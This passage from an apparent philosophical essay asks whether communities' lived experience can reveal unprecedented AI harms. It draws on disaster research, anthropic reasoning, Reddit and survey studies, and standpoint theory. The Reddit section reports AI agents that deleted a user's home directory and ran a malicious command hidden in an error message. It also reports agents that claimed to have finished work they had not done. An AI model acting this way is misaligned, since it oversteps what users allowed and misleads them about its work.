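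When harms strike people separately, pooling their experience should help correct one of the main weaknesses of lived experience, as it did when researchers combined the Uber drivers' records. Pooling cannot do this for a catastrophe that would strike everyone at once, because the whole community has only one sample, as with the five quiet years.

In the same experiment, experiencing a risk sometimes led to better choices than reading about it. In another problem, students could take 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4, which is worth more on average. Among those who learned by clicking, 88% chose the gamble, compared with 36% of those who read the description. People who know about AI catastrophes only from written scenarios may give a vividly described possibility too much weight, which is the opposite of the mistake made by people who know only quiet years. The experiment is only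 indirect evidence about how people judge a catastrophe, because the stakes were a few cents and the probabilities were all at least 2.5%.

### Near misses

Sometimes people experience the beginnings of a disaster, but luck prevents the rest. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that this can make people less careful.

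Two studies tested how near misses affect later decisions. Both included members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In the first, participants decided whether to buy flood insurance, and some had previously escaped flood damage by chance. According to a summary on Newswise, this group chose less insurance than the others, and some of them chose none, even though they had information showing that the risk was high. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate ahead of a possible hurricane, and those who had escaped an earlier one by luck were less willing to leave. The experts showed the same pattern as the public.

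Dillon suggests that people may know that luck saved them and still come to treat the good outcome as more certain. If so, a precursor could leave people less prepared for the larger event than they would have been without it. That would be a bigger problem for participatory methods than premise 3, which is only that the earlier experience is uninformative.

However, the effect depends on what people notice about the near miss. An article on PreventionWeb distinguishes near misses that seem to show resilience from ones that show vulnerability. People tend to relax when a storm passes and nothing happens, but those who learn how close it came to doing serious harm become more likely to take precautions than people who heard only that nothing happened. This matters for AI incidents because most people hear about them from officials and companies. Someone who learns only that the Medicare breach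 did little damage might feel reassured, but might not if they also learn how slowly the warning travelled.

Evidence from real hurricanes is also mixed on whether near misses make people complacent. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran followed the same year. Crisis Response Journal describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that the unnecessary evacuation had played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. But when Hurricane Dorian didn't make landfall in Florida in 2019, residents of flood-prone areas said afterwards that they worried less about flooding. Both findings could be right, because people who worry less may still be willing to leave.

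### Catastrophes that leave no survivors

A catastrophe that kills everyone would leave nobody to report it, so people can never learn about one from experience. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people may underestimate the risk of human extinction. If they treat the worst thing they have experienced as the worst thing that can happen, extinction will always be worse than anything they think possible.

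Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a further claim in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argued that the historical record itself is biased, because people can only find themselves in a world whose past allowed them to exist. Suppose a certain catastrophe had probability *P* of striking during some past period, and humans or their ancestors had probability *Q* of surviving it if it did. Among the possible histories that contain people today, the proportion in which the catastrophe occurred is:

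*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of occurring and a 10% chance of leaving survivors if it did, people looking back would have about a 9% chance of finding it in their past. They would usually find no such event and might conclude that it was rare, even though its chance of occurring had been 50%. If nobody could survive it, no one would ever find it in their past, however high the risk was. Ćirković and colleagues call this missing part of the record the anthropic shadow. They considered asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and exploding stars, and thought that estimates based on past frequencies were too low for the most destructive events.

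The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that people could not discover a past catastrophe that had wiped out life on Earth, but denies that this biases what they should infer from the historical record. In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces fifty marksmen, who all fire and miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, a long run of survival would have been unlikely if the risk of extinction had been high, so the run is some evidence that the risk was low. The formula above applies when *P* is known. Someone estimating *P* should also count the fact of survival, which is less probable when *P* is high and *Q* is low.

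Not everyone accepts that a person's own existence can count as evidence in this way. Some philosophers would say that finding oneself among the survivors is no surprise if the universe is so large that observers were almost certain to arise somewhere. This is part of a wider, unresolved debate about how to reason from the fact that one exists.

A second objection is that the bias may be small in practice. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could have been. They concluded that the risk was probably below 1 in 87,000, and that survivorship bias was unlikely to change the estimate much. The estimate agrees with other evidence, such as how long mammal species typically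 last. The reasoning is much like the calculation for five quiet years, but the upper limit is far lower because it is based on 200,000 years. The estimate does not show that the risk from AI is low, because AI did not exist for nearly all of that time.

The record of AI is too short to be reassuring even if the critics are right about the anthropic shadow, and it is weaker evidence if they are wrong. Only the most extreme scenarios would leave no survivors. A biological attack made possible by AI could kill millions and leave billions of witnesses, and people might live for decades under AI systems that they could no longer correct. Survivors' testimony would come too late to prevent these catastrophes, although it might help with later ones.

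### Larger, stranger and expert-approved

Nearly all of this evidence compares harms of the same kind but different sizes: floods in the same places, hurricanes, and students' losses of points. Premise 3 also covers harms of a different kind, which these studies barely test. Experience that fails to prepare people for a larger flood may still help them with a different kind of harm, depending on which part of the experience they use. A resident's memory of how high the water came may be a bad guide to the next flood, but her knowledge that the warning siren has never worked could be just as useful in a chemical leak.

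Experience of a smaller harm does support a modest conclusion about the magnitude of larger ones, so "no conclusion" is too strong. A two-metre flood proves that floods can reach at least two metres. The people Kates studied mistakenly treated that kind of minimum as a maximum. Someone who had seen AI agents break into another company's servers would be right to conclude that agents can do at least that much, but would make the same mistake if they assumed that agents could do nothing worse.

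The evidence also gives little reason to single out affected communities. Engineers designed the levees and sewers that failed in the study by Kreibich and colleagues, and experts were as complacent as the public after a near miss. In LaFollette, residents dealt with uncertainty by denying that a flood would come, but the engineers who calculated the flood risks also denied their own uncertainty. Travis quotes Kates's complaint that these specialists often underestimated uncertainty and stated a "guesstimate" as fact. One calculation of the thousand-year flood was about one and a half times the size of what another source gave as the maximum probable flood.

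## What people report about AI harms and what they leave out

According to premise 1, communities distinctively add knowledge from harms they have suffered. If so, people writing about AI in their own words should mostly describe things that have happened to them and rarely mention weapons or loss of control. Two studies from 2026 found roughly this. One used unprompted Reddit posts, and the other used people's answers about what could go wrong when someone uses a chatbot. Both support the premise less than they first seem to, because their methods filtered out some of what people know.

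### What people complain about on Reddit

For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a team at Google used a language model to sort 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The posts came from the 1,000 subreddits, or discussion boards, with the highest share of posts about AI harms. The model picked out about 575,000 posts that described such harms and briefly summarized each. It then extracted the main concepts from the summaries, merged those that meant the same thing, and arranged the most common ones into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The researchers did not give it an expert list because they wanted the categories to come from the posts.

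Much of what the posts reported was mundane. The model classified 45% of them as frustration with a product, 16% as errors and made-up facts, and 14% as psychological distress, though a post could fall into several categories. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the writer, which fits premise 1.

The researchers then compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on earlier classifications to divide AI risks into 24 types. Two of them judged that the Reddit categories fully covered 13 types, partly covered eight and missed three. The 11 incomplete matches include the risks that matter most for the four-step argument:

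| Risk type in the MIT repository | Coverage | Closest subjects in the Reddit categories |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Partial | Malware written with AI; tricking a model into misbehaving |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | Partial | Ignored instructions; runaway agents |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | Partial | Cyberattacks; disinformation |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | Partial | Runaway agents |
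| Loss of human agency | Partial | Runaway agents; dependence on AI; no human to appeal to |
| Governance failure | Partial | Poor moderation and redress on platforms |
| Competitive dynamics | Partial | Exaggerated marketing |
| Lack of transparency | Partial | Unexplained bans, bills and policy changes |
| Concentration of power | None | |
| Environmental harm | None | |
| AI welfare and rights | None | |

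The Reddit categories included cyberattacks but not weapons development. The match for AI pursuing its own goals is loose, because a chatbot that ignores a request for a shorter answer probably isn't pursuing a goal of its own.

The researchers say their categories reliably cover the risks that experts have established, which seems an overstatement when they cover only 13 out of 24. But the MIT repository is an imperfect standard, because it records what researchers have written about, and some of its entries are forecasts that nobody has yet been able to check.

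### What the posts added

The clearest addition was grief over AI companions. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users had become attached to. Posts about loss surged then and again in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o permanently. The classification model assigned about 8,500 posts to this subcategory. The researchers could see the effect of a product change within days, much faster than experts revise their lists.

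Some of the other additions give new detail about problems experts had already listed. About 34,000 posts concerned the algorithms that set pay and assign jobs in gig work, much like the Uber drivers' complaints. The researchers present this as missing from the MIT repository, but in their own comparison they also match it to two of the repository's types (unequal performance across groups and declining job quality).

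The posts most relevant to loss of control are about AI agents. Nearly 9,000 posts fall into a subcategory for runaway agents, and posts about agents and security rose steeply in early 2026 as companies released tools that could act on a user's computer. Most of the runaway-agent posts describe an agent doing something consequential that the user had not approved and could not interrupt in time. One person came back to find that an agent had deleted their home directory. Another described a coding agent that hit an installation error with a malicious command hidden in the error message. The agent ran the command to try to fix the error, which let a hacker into the computer.

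For a short time, these people could not stop an AI system that was acting against their intentions. Their experience was a small precursor of loss of control, and they wrote about it before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The precursor is weak because clumsiness explains a deleted directory at least as well as any goal of the agent's own, and none of the published examples describes an agent that resisted being switched off. The researchers also did not check whether the events in the posts had happened. Still, even if premise 1 is entirely true, people could have suffered harms that bear on the larger harm of losing control.

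Some of the posts concern harms that had not happened. One person had confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot, then deleted the account and was "terrified" that the chats would leak. As far as this person knew, nothing had leaked. They knew exactly what they had typed and how exposure would hurt them, and they knew this from their situation rather than from having been harmed. This is a small counterexample to premise 1.

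### How the method produced part of the gap

The researchers kept a post about a hypothetical harm only if its author clearly expressed distress, such as anxiety or dread. They also told the model to exclude posts that did not explicitly refer to an AI tool. These rules would exclude a calm post about how a chatbot might help someone make a pathogen, and might exclude an anxious post about where technology is heading.

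The researchers checked 100 of the model's decisions by hand and estimated that it had caught 97% of the posts that met their definition of an AI harm, although 30% of the posts it kept did not meet the definition. The 97% measures how well the model followed the rules and does not cover posts that the rules were meant to exclude.

Some anxious posts about catastrophe probably did make it into the data, but the categories make them hard to identify. The fourth-largest of the 47 subcategories, with 40,959 posts, covers anxiety and existential distress caused by AI. Its definition includes both "existential threat narratives" and fear of losing a career, so the total doesn't show how many people were writing about extinction and how many about their jobs. Someone who panicked about AI wiping out humanity would be counted there as a case of psychological harm. The researchers did not match this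 subcategory to any of the 24 risk types in the MIT repository, so the data could have included thousands of posts about an AI takeover without improving the match for AI pursuing its own goals.

Rare topics dropped out at the next stage. The model had merged its concepts into a list of about 43,000, but the researchers kept only the 20,000 that occurred in the most posts. The model then had to fit all of these into a short two-level list. The smallest surviving subcategory, on plagiarism, had 1,324 posts, so a few hundred people could have written careful posts about AI and weapons without producing a category. The researchers looked into the missing and partly missing themes and found that posts about them exist but make up too small a share of the data. They attributed this to Reddit's focus on individual, everyday matters.

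Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the researchers expect the categories they drew from it to underrepresent harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. Participatory methods often aim specifically to reach these groups. The researchers also say that they focused on harms that better design could fix, and that labour economists or environmental scientists might have highlighted others.

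### Unreported and unknown

A harm is unreported if it does not appear in the data, and unknown if people are unaware of it. A risk appears in the Reddit categories only if people know about it, think it worth a post, connect it to an AI tool, and either have suffered it or sound distressed. Enough people must also do this to outnumber those writing about something else. A risk can drop out at any of these steps, and only the first depends on what people know.

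How much silence reveals depends on how likely an informed person was to speak. Suppose a fraction *k* of a group knows about a risk, each of these people mentions it with probability *r*, and nobody else does. Among the people who don't mention it, the fraction who know about it is:

*k*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *kr*)

If 80% of the group know about the risk but only 1% of those would mention it, 79.8% of the people who stay silent also know, so their silence is almost no evidence of ignorance. If 90% of those who know would mention it, only 29% of the silent people know, and silence becomes fairly good evidence of ignorance. A forum where people complain about a software update is surely closer to the first case.

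Polls suggest what people have in mind when asked directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports another poll, in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. So large majorities have at least heard of the two kinds of risk that hardly appear in the Reddit categories.

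The comparison is rough because the polls sampled different people and came out in the autumn of 2026, after the Reddit data ends and after heavy news coverage of rogue agents. A pollster's question can also put an idea into someone's head. But the polls do show how little we can infer from what a person chooses to bring up. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main concern about AI is losing jobs, including his own. He can picture driverless trucks running on the motorway all day and night. His answer doesn't mean he has never heard of AI escaping human control.

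Polls also don't show that people know much about these risks. A person may fear human extinction without being able to describe a single step in how it would come about. The polls make it unlikely that people on Reddit stayed silent because they had never thought about the subject, but they don't show whether those people had anything useful to add.

### What people notice when someone asks

Li and colleagues did ask, but about much more ordinary failures. In August 2025 they surveyed 960 people in the United States, each of whom read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. The scenarios, many of which came from reported incidents, illustrated 12 failure modes (recurring ways generative AI goes wrong).

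Half of the participants read only what the user was trying to do, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to name something that could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong (Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal containing nuts) and rated how likely this was to happen in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

Eight experts in responsible AI, seven of them students, had checked beforehand whether the scenarios illustrated the intended failures. For 21 of the 24 scenarios, at least three of the four experts who saw the scenario agreed with the researchers' explanation. None of the experts took the survey, so the study cannot show whether experts would have noticed more than the public did.

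Participants mostly named failures they could see in a chatbot's answers. When they explained their general opinion of what generative AI can do, 15.3% of responses mentioned made-up facts and 10.5% mentioned otherwise poor answers. When they had to name something that could go wrong in a scenario, the figures rose to 26.7% and 27.8%. They rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect and use data, although both are common in reported incidents. They also rarely mentioned companies' failure to make clear what a system can and can't do. Li and colleagues conclude that people are more alert to failures they experience directly and often unaware of those that come from decisions about design and release.

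That supports premise 1 well, but part of the conclusion infers that people don't know about a problem because they didn't mention it. The question asked for "something" that could go wrong, so a person who named made-up facts had no need to add data collection. Most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged people from thinking about users who mean harm. People may also notice a problem but lack the words to report it, a point Li and colleagues credit to Abercrombie (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*.

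In one scenario, a bored user asks Waso for the addresses of fun places nearby. Among the roughly 20 people who read only this much, the most common worries were wasted time and physical injury. In the full version, Waso replies with a real person's name, address, email and phone number. Ten of the roughly 20 people who read that version mentioned the disclosure of private information. They had just read about it, but they readily saw why it mattered, which suggests that the first group missed this harm more because nothing prompted them to think of it than because they wouldn't have understood it.

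A few participants showed gaps in their knowledge. One described AI as "non biased and fact based". A false statement like this is much stronger evidence of ignorance than an omission.

The failures people mention first don't even reliably show which ones they think are likely. Participants most often volunteered bad answers, but those who read about a failure rated problems with how people use AI as most likely. Everyone who read about students getting a chatbot to write their essays thought it very likely.

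Physical harms got lower ratings than other kinds, perhaps partly because people expect to be careful when the stakes are high. One participant had asked AI for recipes but would not do so for a friend with an allergy, because "it could be life and death". That caution, learned from experience of smaller mistakes, is reasonable for recipes, but it would not protect the participant from an AI system that somebody else had chosen to use.

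Environmental harm is the clearest example of a harm that people know about but don't report. It has no category of its own in the Reddit study, and Li and colleagues left it out of their scenarios because it rarely arises in a single conversation with a chatbot. Yet when they asked people about AI's overall impact, 11.6% of responses raised it, almost as many as the 12.8% that raised job losses. They conducted the survey in the middle of the period that the Reddit posts cover.

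Li and colleagues suspect that people had learned about the environmental harms from the media. If so, affected people have this knowledge but it isn't distinctively theirs, and a defender of premise 1 can accept that.

### The view from a user's position

The studies give a fairly consistent picture of what AI users can see. Users see a wrong answer, an unexpected bill, a suspended account or an empty folder, and they know how it affected them. They don't see where a company got its training data, which tests it skipped or why it released a product when it did. The findings are more credible because the two teams reached similar results with very different methods. But participants in both studies were mostly American and familiar with AI, and 93% of those in the survey used generative AI tools.

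The few people who didn't use AI products were more likely to bring up how companies collect data. Li and colleagues suggest that these people already knew about the data collection and were put off using AI by it, in which case their knowledge did not come from experience of the products.

Users can also find out about a hidden decision when a company discloses it. About 8,100 Reddit posts complained that companies had trained AI on people's data without their consent. One person hadn't noticed for two years that a platform's partner was using comments from the platform's members, and was horrified to find out.

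AI agents may make even the visible part less reliable. Several Reddit users described agents that reported finishing work they had not done. One person's agent repeatedly said that a system was fully set up, and the user learned only by testing it that part of it did not exist. Until then, the system had seemed to work. An AI system that hid harmful actions would also seem to work, so a lack of complaints from its users would not show that it was safe.

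Users are even less likely to report weapons uplift, meaning AI help with making weapons. Someone who gets good advice on making a pathogen has no reason to complain about the chatbot, and the eventual victims may never have used it. A study of users' complaints is therefore unlikely to reveal this risk, however much the public knows about it.

Neither study tested whether experiencing AI harms helps people anticipate worse ones. That would require giving people with and without the experience the same task, about weapons or loss of control rather than recipes and essays. Neither study asked about AI systems that do not exist yet, though some other studies do. The Reddit researchers leave it to future work to test whether users' fears are a reliable early sign of later harms.

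Both studies also reveal more about lived experience than about community knowledge. The Reddit researchers had only some of the comments, so they left them all out and lost most of the discussion. Survey participants each answered alone, typically in about seven minutes. In either study, the Uber drivers who doubted the company's cut would have appeared as individuals with a complaint about pay, and the pattern in their combined records would have stayed hidden.

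## Why standpoint theorists separate a standpoint from experience

The people in those two studies mostly described AI individually, from their own experience. Standpoint theorists, philosophers who study how people's places in society affect what they know, would not expect this to reveal the most valuable knowledge a community can have. They argue that marginalised people can reach a critical understanding of their society. This understanding, which they call a standpoint, draws on experience but takes more than experience to reach.

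If a community can have a standpoint as well as knowledge from past harms, premise 1 may leave out the standpoint, which could apply to the future as well as the past.

### The three theses

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, sets out standpoint theory as three theses.

The situated knowledge thesis is that people's social positions affect what they experience, and therefore what they can know. An architect can be an expert on city blocks and still know less than a wheelchair user about where a wheelchair gets stuck. *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression* (Toole, 2019) states the thesis more exactly, saying that for certain propositions, whether someone is in a position to know them depends on social facts about that person. Because this version covers only certain propositions, it doesn't imply that social position makes a difference on every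 subject.

The epistemic privilege thesis is that marginalised people, or people who share their standpoint, know better about some things. Toole thinks philosophers have treated two separate claims as one in this thesis. The first is that a marginalised position can itself give people an advantage on a question, by which she means that they are more likely to answer it correctly because they have more evidence or reason better with it. The second is that a standpoint gives people a less distorted understanding of how society works.

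The achievement thesis is that nobody has a standpoint automatically. People have to work for it, usually together.

Without the achievement thesis, it would be hard to state standpoint theory in a form worth defending. Engelstad (2025), in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, argues that the theory could then claim only that people with different experiences know different things, which is trivially true, or that a woman of colour has the correct understanding of racism and sexism simply because she is a woman of colour, which is obviously false.

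Another of Toole's examples shows the difference between a position and a standpoint. Two students, Elsabeth and Janie, have classes on the upper floors of a college in Manhattan. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, so she waits for the lift and often has to wait again for someone to open a door. When the college surveys students about access, she lists the building's problems, while Janie reports that it seems fine. The philosopher Kai Milanovich argues that Elsabeth has an advantage over Janie here but doesn't yet have a standpoint, because she has learned this just by getting to class. She would be developing one if she worked out with others why the college had accepted such a building and who else had trouble using it.

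### From the factory to feminist philosophy

Standpoint theory began with Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who thought that workers were better placed than factory owners to understand capitalism. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács developed the idea in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He argued that workers, because they sell their own labour, could come to see that what looks like a trade in things is really a relationship between people. He distinguished this understanding, which he thought most workers had not yet reached, from what individual workers actually believed. His distinction is an early form of the achievement thesis.

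In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock applied the argument to women. Marxists had concentrated on paid work and largely neglected the cooking, cleaning and childcare that workers depended on. Hartsock argued that the division of labour between men and women limited what men could understand about society and made a feminist standpoint possible.

Later theorists disagreed about who could share such a standpoint. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote in 1986 about Black women as "outsiders within", such as domestic servants who saw white families at close range without belonging to them. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, reads Collins as holding that only Black women can have the standpoint that grows out of such experiences. The philosopher Sandra Harding thought what mattered was where an inquiry started. Women's lives raise questions a researcher might otherwise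 never ask, such as whether nature or culture gave women a second shift of work at home, and a man can investigate that question too.

In 2003, the philosopher of science Alison Wylie distinguished especially clearly between a social location and a standpoint. In her account, a standpoint includes an awareness of how power affects what people know, including what one knows oneself. Toole adds a comparison between the work of reaching a standpoint and the training of an expert.

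### How women named sexual harassment

The best-known method for reaching a standpoint is consciousness-raising, in which people meet to discuss their lives and look for patterns. Hester (2024), in *Sight Beyond Site*, traces the practice to the American civil rights movement and to communist organisers in Cuba and China. Feminist groups adopted it, and it became one of the women's movement's main methods.

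Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) includes a famous example from a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller. Carmita Wood had worked at Cornell University for eight years and had an office job in the department of nuclear physics. In Vanello's retelling (*Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, 2025), an eminent professor would jiggle his crotch when he stood near her desk and brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. After a Christmas party, he trapped her in a lift and kissed her. Wood developed pains in her back and neck, asked for a transfer, didn't get one and resigned.

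When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say on the form why she had left her job. She was ashamed and did not know how to describe what had happened, so she cited personal reasons. The state denied her claim.

Wood then asked for help from Lin Farley, who taught a course at Cornell on women and work. Farley's students had already told her similar stories about their own jobs. When the women met, they found that they had all had similar experiences. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. After considering "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", they settled on "sexual harassment".

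Wood had years of lived experience of the harm before she could describe it to an official, and a survey might have recorded her as someone who left for personal reasons. Once the women had a name for harassment and saw it as a pattern that drove women out of their jobs, they could recognise it in workplaces they had never visited and ask an employer what would happen to the next secretary who complained.

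Toole gives an example from her own life. In her last year at school, a recruiter from a historically Black college came to offer her a scholarship, but when he saw her, he handed her a packet of information and left. She felt hurt but didn't understand why. Years later she learned the word "colourism", which the novelist Alice Walker had used for prejudice between people of the same race based on how light or dark their skin is. Toole, a fairly light-skinned biracial woman, concluded that the recruiter had been surprised and perhaps disappointed. She then began to notice colourism elsewhere, including in which Black actresses got film parts.

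In both cases the understanding came after the harm. Farley's group had many similar experiences to compare, but a group that met to discuss a permanent loss of control over AI would have none. So consciousness-raising could help people understand a harm that has never happened only through what they learned by discussing other harms.

### Applying a standpoint to the future

A standpoint is knowledge of how a social order works, and such knowledge is general. Suppose a group concludes that organisations tend to ignore complaints from people who can't take their business elsewhere. That conclusion is about organisations of a certain type, including ones that don't exist yet, so it could support a prediction about how an organisation would respond to the first signs of an unprecedented harm.

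Toole's comparison of a standpoint with expertise supports this distinction. She draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that an expert must be able to answer new questions in a field, not just remember the answers to old ones. A patient with a racing heart and a flushed face may think they are having panic attacks, while a doctor with the same information recognises high blood pressure. Toole argues that consciousness-raising likewise gives people concepts that help them notice evidence and draw conclusions from it. But a doctor's training helps with new patients because their bodies work much like those of earlier patients. Similarly, a standpoint should help with new events only to the extent that the same social forces are at work in them.

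A defender of premise 1 could answer that a standpoint still comes from harms people have suffered, just less directly. This is fair if the premise is about the source of a community's knowledge, since Farley's group would have had nothing to discuss without such experiences. But a premise only about the source doesn't limit what the knowledge can be about, so the critic needs premise 3 to set that limit.

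Most of the evidence for premise 3, which rules out learning about one harm from a very different one, concerns people who underestimated floods. A standpoint theorist can accept that evidence, because estimating the size of a disaster is different from predicting how an organisation will treat a warning. If organisations treat warnings about very different dangers in similar ways, someone who learned from one kind of harm how complaints are handled could say something useful about another.

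### Threats that people see coming

Some marginalised people also learn from harms they manage to avoid. Engelstad reports that the philosopher José Medina, in *The Epistemology of Resistance* (2013), argues that oppressed people often have to anticipate what others will do to protect their own well-being, and sometimes their lives. They may develop expertise that nobody else needs.

An undocumented worker who has never been arrested may know which employers call the police, which streets to avoid and when a friendly question is really a check on her papers. Premise 1 counts only harms that members have suffered, so it misses what she has learned from living in her situation and avoiding arrest. A critic could reply that she probably knows people who have been arrested, and that the danger is familiar to her community. She can predict the next instance of a known threat, but this skill depends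 on knowing what police officers and employers want, and she might have no such knowledge of an AI system.

Hester is more interested in how people can understand what they have never experienced. She writes that lived experience "can only take us so far". People can feel the effects of a social system, but they never experience the whole system at once, so they have to use abstract reasoning to understand it. They also use imagination, which she treats as closely related to reason because it lets people think about situations that do not exist.

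Hester's argument strengthens the reply to premise 1 by explaining how a community could reach conclusions that go beyond its members' experience. It also makes those conclusions less distinctive, because if they come from reason and imagination, engineers have those abilities too.

Hester does suggest that some people get more practice at imagining other points of view. Members of marginalised groups often have to consider how they appear to the people with power over them, who seldom have to do the same. She also cites the writer Frankie Huang, who observes that people of colour grow up following stories about white characters and become good at finding parallels with their own lives. This account is plausible, but Hester supports it with essays and theory rather than tests, and it doesn't follow that the skill extends to imagining how an AI system would behave.

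Imagination can also mislead. Hester borrows a distinction from psychology between assimilation, in which people fit something new into ideas they already have, and accommodation, in which they change their ideas to fit the new thing. Someone trying to picture an unfamiliar danger may turn it into a familiar one. That risk seems especially serious when a harm works in a new way, since the familiar part of the picture may be wrong.

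### Whether outsiders can learn it too

A standpoint may apply to the future, but premise 1 is about what communities distinctively add. Several philosophers sympathetic to standpoint theory doubt that marginalised people have any knowledge that others could not acquire.

Lidal Dror argues that oppressed people tend to know more about oppression because they have more relevant experience and stronger reasons to understand it. He thinks this advantage depends on circumstances and that other people could gain it. His reason, which Vanello quotes, is that oppression is wrong largely because of objective features of how people are treated, such as whether they have equal freedom. Others can study those features. Dror thinks the abilities they can acquire include "seeing oppression in new contexts", which the reply to premise 1 requires.

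Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like. A woman who has been harassed has special authority about how frightening it was. Vanello thinks philosophers have neglected this sort of understanding. He says historians born after the Holocaust can explain how it came about, but only survivors can convey what it means to live with having been through it. He argues that grasping that meaning is part of understanding the evil.

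Vanello's point seems right, but it doesn't help much in finding unprecedented harms. Knowing what it is like to suffer a wrong helps people judge how bad that wrong is, but doesn't obviously help them judge whether a different one will occur. Nobody yet knows what it would feel like to live through a catastrophic loss of control of AI.

Tilton argues that members of dominant groups can achieve the standpoints of marginalised ones. Her examples include two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller's pioneering 1975 book about rape suggested that Black men were more likely than white men to be rapists, and the activist Angela Davis criticised her for this racist myth. Brownmiller had not learned from her experience as a woman how sexism and racism worked together. Being white made her mistake more likely, but not inevitable, since the historian Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had already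 exposed the same myth in 1972.

Tilton still thinks marginalisation matters, for three reasons. It gives people evidence of how others keep them subordinate. It creates a conflict between what society says about them and what they know of themselves. And it gives them an incentive to understand what is happening, because they are the ones harmed. Someone without these advantages can reach the standpoint by starting from other people's experiences, reading their work and talking to them. Tilton warns that this is hard to do well. Some white feminists have read and cited women of colour, professed love for them and still misunderstood them.

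If Tilton is right, an AI company's engineers could learn to see their company as its critics do. In theory, the company would then need the critics less. In practice, the engineers would have to learn from somebody, and they would have weaker reasons to make the effort. So "distinctively" in premise 1 could mean that only the community can supply the knowledge, or that the community is the most likely place to find it. Standpoint theory better supports the second meaning, which is enough for a team deciding whom to consult.

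The contingent version of the theory also affects whom such a team should ask. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) treats social position as a rough proxy for experience, incentives and contact with others who know about oppression. A researcher who knows only that two people belong to the same minority has no reason to prefer either as an informant, but if she learns that only one of them has suffered discrimination, she should usually ask that person. A panel chosen to match the population by race, sex and age could therefore miss the people with the most relevant knowledge.

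### Achievement or a majority vote

Liam Kofi Bright objects to the achievement thesis. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), he proposes that a marginalised group's standpoint on an important question is just the view that most of its members hold. He worries that if a standpoint is an achievement, educated people will decide what counts as achieving it, and will tend to conclude that the group shares their views. The same worry applies to Lukács, whose theory allowed a party to claim that it knew what workers thought better than the workers did.

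Bright's defence of the majority relies on a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

If 101 people vote and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. So a group can be very reliable even if its members are only slightly reliable. But if each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has only about a 2% chance. Condorcet's jury theorem therefore supports trusting the majority only on questions where each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and only if they don't all make the same mistake for the same reason.

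Milanovich replies to Bright that marginalised people can share the false beliefs of the society around them. Most members of a group might accept propaganda, or a prejudice against another marginalised group, and on Bright's account that belief would become the group's standpoint. Milanovich thinks a standpoint should include an explanation of how the group came to believe what it does. Milanovich denies that this has to produce a party line, because people can keep revising a standpoint, and one that doesn't fit the members' experience has failed.

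Engelstad gives reasons to take false beliefs seriously, citing research by the psychologist John Jost, who found that 40% to 50% of people in disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show an unconscious bias against their own group. Such tests measure quick associations rather than considered opinions, so we can't put the figures into Condorcet's formula. Engelstad also describes a poor single mother who blames herself for her troubles because she is too exhausted to ask why nurseries are so expensive. She doesn't have time to think about it and begin to campaign until her child is older. Other people give up on understanding their situation because nothing they have learned has made a difference. Engelstad calls this epistemic hopelessness.

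Her remedy is for people to work together. A group can share the effort, take its members seriously and make it safer to disagree with an authority. She adds that some groups will fail at this or become overconfident.

Milanovich has the better account of what happened at Cornell. If someone had asked women employees in 1970 to vote on why women like Wood left their jobs, many might well have answered "personal reasons". But Bright's worry about who gets to judge remains. Toole and Tilton both acknowledge that it is hard to tell who has achieved a standpoint, and both leave the problem open. A research team can quickly count votes, but it has no comparable test for whether the people on its advisory panel understand their society or have merely learned to talk as though they did.

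### Two questions for a claimants' union

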